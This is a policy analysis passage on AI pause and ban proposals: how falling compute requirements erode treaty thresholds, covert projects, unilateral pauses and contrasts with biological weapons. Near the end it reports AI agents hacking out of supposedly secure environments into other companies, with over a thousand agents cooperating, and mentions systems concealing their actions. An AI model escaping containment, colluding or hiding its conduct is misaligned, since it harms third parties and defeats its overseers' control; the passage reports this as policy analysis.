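How long a threshold remains effective depends on how quickly the requirement falls. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches a hundredth of today's amount after ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years. That is about 4.2 years at threefold a year (4.605 ÷ 1.099) and about 1.1 years at sixtyfold (4.605 ÷ 4.094).

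| Computation needed, compared with today | Time at threefold a year | Time at sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

Suppose a dangerous model would need 10²⁶ operations on the day the draft treaty took effect, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Under the slow estimate, the requirement would fall below 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and inspectors could then approve the model by mistake. After 8.4 years it would fall below 10²², and nobody would need approval. Under the fast estimate, it would cross the first threshold after thirteen months and the second about thirteen months later, and negotiating a treaty could easily take longer than that.

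Governments could lower the limit as training became more efficient. To match a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it 81-fold in four years, from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²². Each cut would bring more ordinary work under the ban, including small models that safety researchers train for experiments, and give inspectors more sites to visit. Barnett expects this kind of control to become infeasible if training keeps getting more efficient, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could produce a catastrophically dangerous model.

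Both estimates come from years when thousands of people worked openly on better training methods with very large budgets, so a ban would probably slow the gains. If restrictions on research reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold fall would take 11.4 years. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasts more than a few months would need such restrictions. But Carlsmith points out that research is much harder to monitor than chips, and that as methods improve, any computing power outside the controls can do more.

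As a threshold becomes less effective, more kinds of groups could also run a hidden project. In the first years, only a state would have enough chips. Later, a small company or a criminal group, which can't call in government experts, might be able to afford it. The average hidden project would therefore probably get less testing the longer the ban lasted.

On the other hand, a small group that trained a model five years into the ban might only match what companies had legally built before it. If safety research had stayed legal, outside researchers would have had those five years to study models of that strength and publish the faults they found. The danger is much greater if the group passes the level at which everyone else stopped, because nobody would have tested such a model. A ban that exempts research on existing models would therefore give some protection even against people who break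 it.

### Covert projects and the collapse of a deal

The most detailed public forecasts of cheating come from the designers of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes Plan A as mainly a recommendation, not a prediction, so the forecasts of cheating apply only if governments first accept an ambitious agreement.

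One member of the group estimates that a competently run covert project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Another member thinks the figure for an American project would be similar, but the group has studied that case less closely. Either government might never try. Because Plan A would publish nearly all research, a hidden project could also use other people's algorithms. The group roughly guesses that 38% of total AI progress would reach covert projects this way, because about half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data. The rest comes from more computing power, which is easier to guard.

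If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds each year, a hidden project with half a percent of the world's chips could, after about 4.8 years, train anything that all the world's chips could have trained when the deal began. The speed of algorithmic progress therefore matters more to Plan A than the exact number of stolen chips, which is why the plan aims to slow that progress.

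The group member who compared the two risks puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force them to respond, at about 20% in the first ten years. A co-author puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades at about 50% over the same period. A covert project would have worse outcomes than a failed deal, but only by a factor of about 1.3. Multiplying the 20% by 1.3 gives 26, against 50 for the deal failing, so on these figures failure of the deal is nearly twice as large a risk.

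A deal that collapses after several years could leave the world worse off than no deal, because governments and companies would have built many more chips in the meantime and could race much faster. Plan A suggests putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its own site, so each would prepare to destroy its own on leaving. Plan A accepts that this looks strange, but the proposal reflects how hard it expects a safe return from a slowdown to be.

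Projects in a renewed race would not need to hide, but testing would suffer because every developer would be in a hurry, which is already a complaint about legal AI companies in 2026. A shorter agreement would be less likely to fail and restart the race. If the 50% chance of failure were spread evenly over ten years, the agreement would have about a 7% chance of failing in any one year, and a three-year agreement would have about a 19% chance of failing before it ended.

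These probabilities are guesses, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI agreements. Nuclear history gives some reason to worry that an agreement would collapse. The test moratorium that began in 1958 ended after less than three years, when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing.

### Pausing alone

A ban in one country, or a pause at one company, could also move the work elsewhere without anyone hiding it. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong post, includes the prediction that motivated developers would turn to less visible ways of reaching advanced AI, and that nobody could then count on America getting there first. Leicht's critic instead expects that if Congress tried to pause AI in the United States alone, the national security establishment would object, and the president would either veto the pause or try to negotiate an international one.

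Companies face the same problem. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed the July letter said that no laboratory could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the autumn this became a public quarrel about what a worried company or employee should do if nobody else will stop.

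Scott Alexander started the debate with an essay against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". His first choice is still a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is for the companies that care most about safety to agree on a pause among themselves. If both fail, he would rather the careful companies stayed in the race, built very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, used the lead to make it safer, and released it only just before a careless competitor caught up. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as the openly aggressive plan of trusting the good side to win.

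Alexander's argument is the composition effect applied to companies, since the careful ones would stop first. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) adds a reason why the others might then become less careful. Safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, the lead would disappear, and everyone would take bigger risks. An AI company sponsored the post, but Decker says the views are independent of the sponsorship.

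Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can adjust the terms later if other companies or countries want to join.

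An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and, if its rivals joined a pause, everyone would gain 24 months for safety work. If the company stopped for good and nobody followed, it would lose its whole lead. Counting only months of safety work, stopping is worthwhile if the chance that others join is above 20%, because 0.20 × 24 equals 0.80 × 6. Irving's version, a pause that ends after three months without a response, would lose only half the lead, so the chance need only be above 11%. Anyone who thinks rivals would almost never join should still prefer Alexander's.

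AI Futures does not expect the leader in the AI race to be far ahead or to slow down alone. If that is right, the leader would give up little by pausing, and Alexander's fallback would leave it little time to make its system safe.

Alexander had also argued that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others did than to pause first. Irving answers that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do. Irving's own plan has the same problem, because a company would have to judge from equally ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really followed.

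Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, considers the practical differences smaller than they look, since Alexander still backs a global pause. Mowshowitz also argues that people who resign from leading laboratories and raise the alarm do have an effect. There is some support for this in September's events, when Amodei published the call for a slowdown days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, though the timing alone can't show that the resignation led to the call.

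Companies have made promises of this kind before. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors quote earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complain that none has taken meaningful steps. That is a little unfair to Anthropic. A day before the press release, Nolan (2026) reported a partial pause in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause was a small example of what Irving describes, a company stopping some of its own work without first getting anyone else to agree.

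A unilateral pause of Irving's kind would have mixed effects on safety testing. The company that paused would probably test more, because it would have moved people into alignment work, but the best models might soon come from companies that test less, perhaps in other countries. Those companies would still be working legally, and outsiders could examine whatever they released. The loss of oversight would therefore be smaller than critics expect from a ban, since their argument is mostly about laboratories that nobody can find.

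### How AI differs from biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a ban that some members might secretly break. Supporters of an AI ban hope secrecy would hamper an illegal AI project as it hampered the smaller biological weapons programmes. But an AI system is a different kind of thing from a weapon, which weakens the comparison.

In the August debate over a pause, antra argued that a hidden AI system could write software or analyse intelligence every day, whereas a secret stock of anthrax does little for its owner. A secret project can also survive longer if its output covers its costs.

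Daily use would also be a kind of test, one that the Soviet weapons programme never had. People who rely on a system soon notice obvious mistakes, but they are much less likely to notice if it conceals what it is doing. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' break-in, and a small hidden project would have far fewer people watching.

Training a frontier model takes tacit knowledge, as weapons work does, but a finished model is much easier to copy than a weapon because it is just a file. The weights of the best freely available models take up about a terabyte, and a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Microbes copy themselves too, but a stolen model is ready to use, while turning a stolen culture into a weapon takes much more work. One secret project could supply many users who had tested nothing and did not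 know what its makers had tested.

Copying also makes it hard to end a programme. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on many chips. The agency in the Sanders–Casar bill could watch a company delete a superintelligent system and still not know whether another copy existed. Barnett therefore thinks governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Until a model is trained, inspectors can concentrate on a few large sites, but afterwards they would have to watch every small group of chips that could run a copy.

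AI and biological weapons also fail in different ways. Most of the danger from a weapons laboratory comes from something getting out, so good filters and gloves prevent most accidents even when scientists don't fully understand the microbe. AI agents, however, can find their own way out. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. OpenAI's agents did so after more than a thousand of them found each other and began to cooperate, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed. Many faults of this kind will appear only when people give AI systems real tools and work.

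The owner of a hidden system would have to do the same to benefit from it, and would face those faults without outside help. Victims of an attack might notice it, much as doctors in Sverdlovsk noticed their patients' illness, but they might not learn whose AI was responsible. The owner would risk prison by reporting a fault, so other developers might learn about it only when their own agents developed it too.
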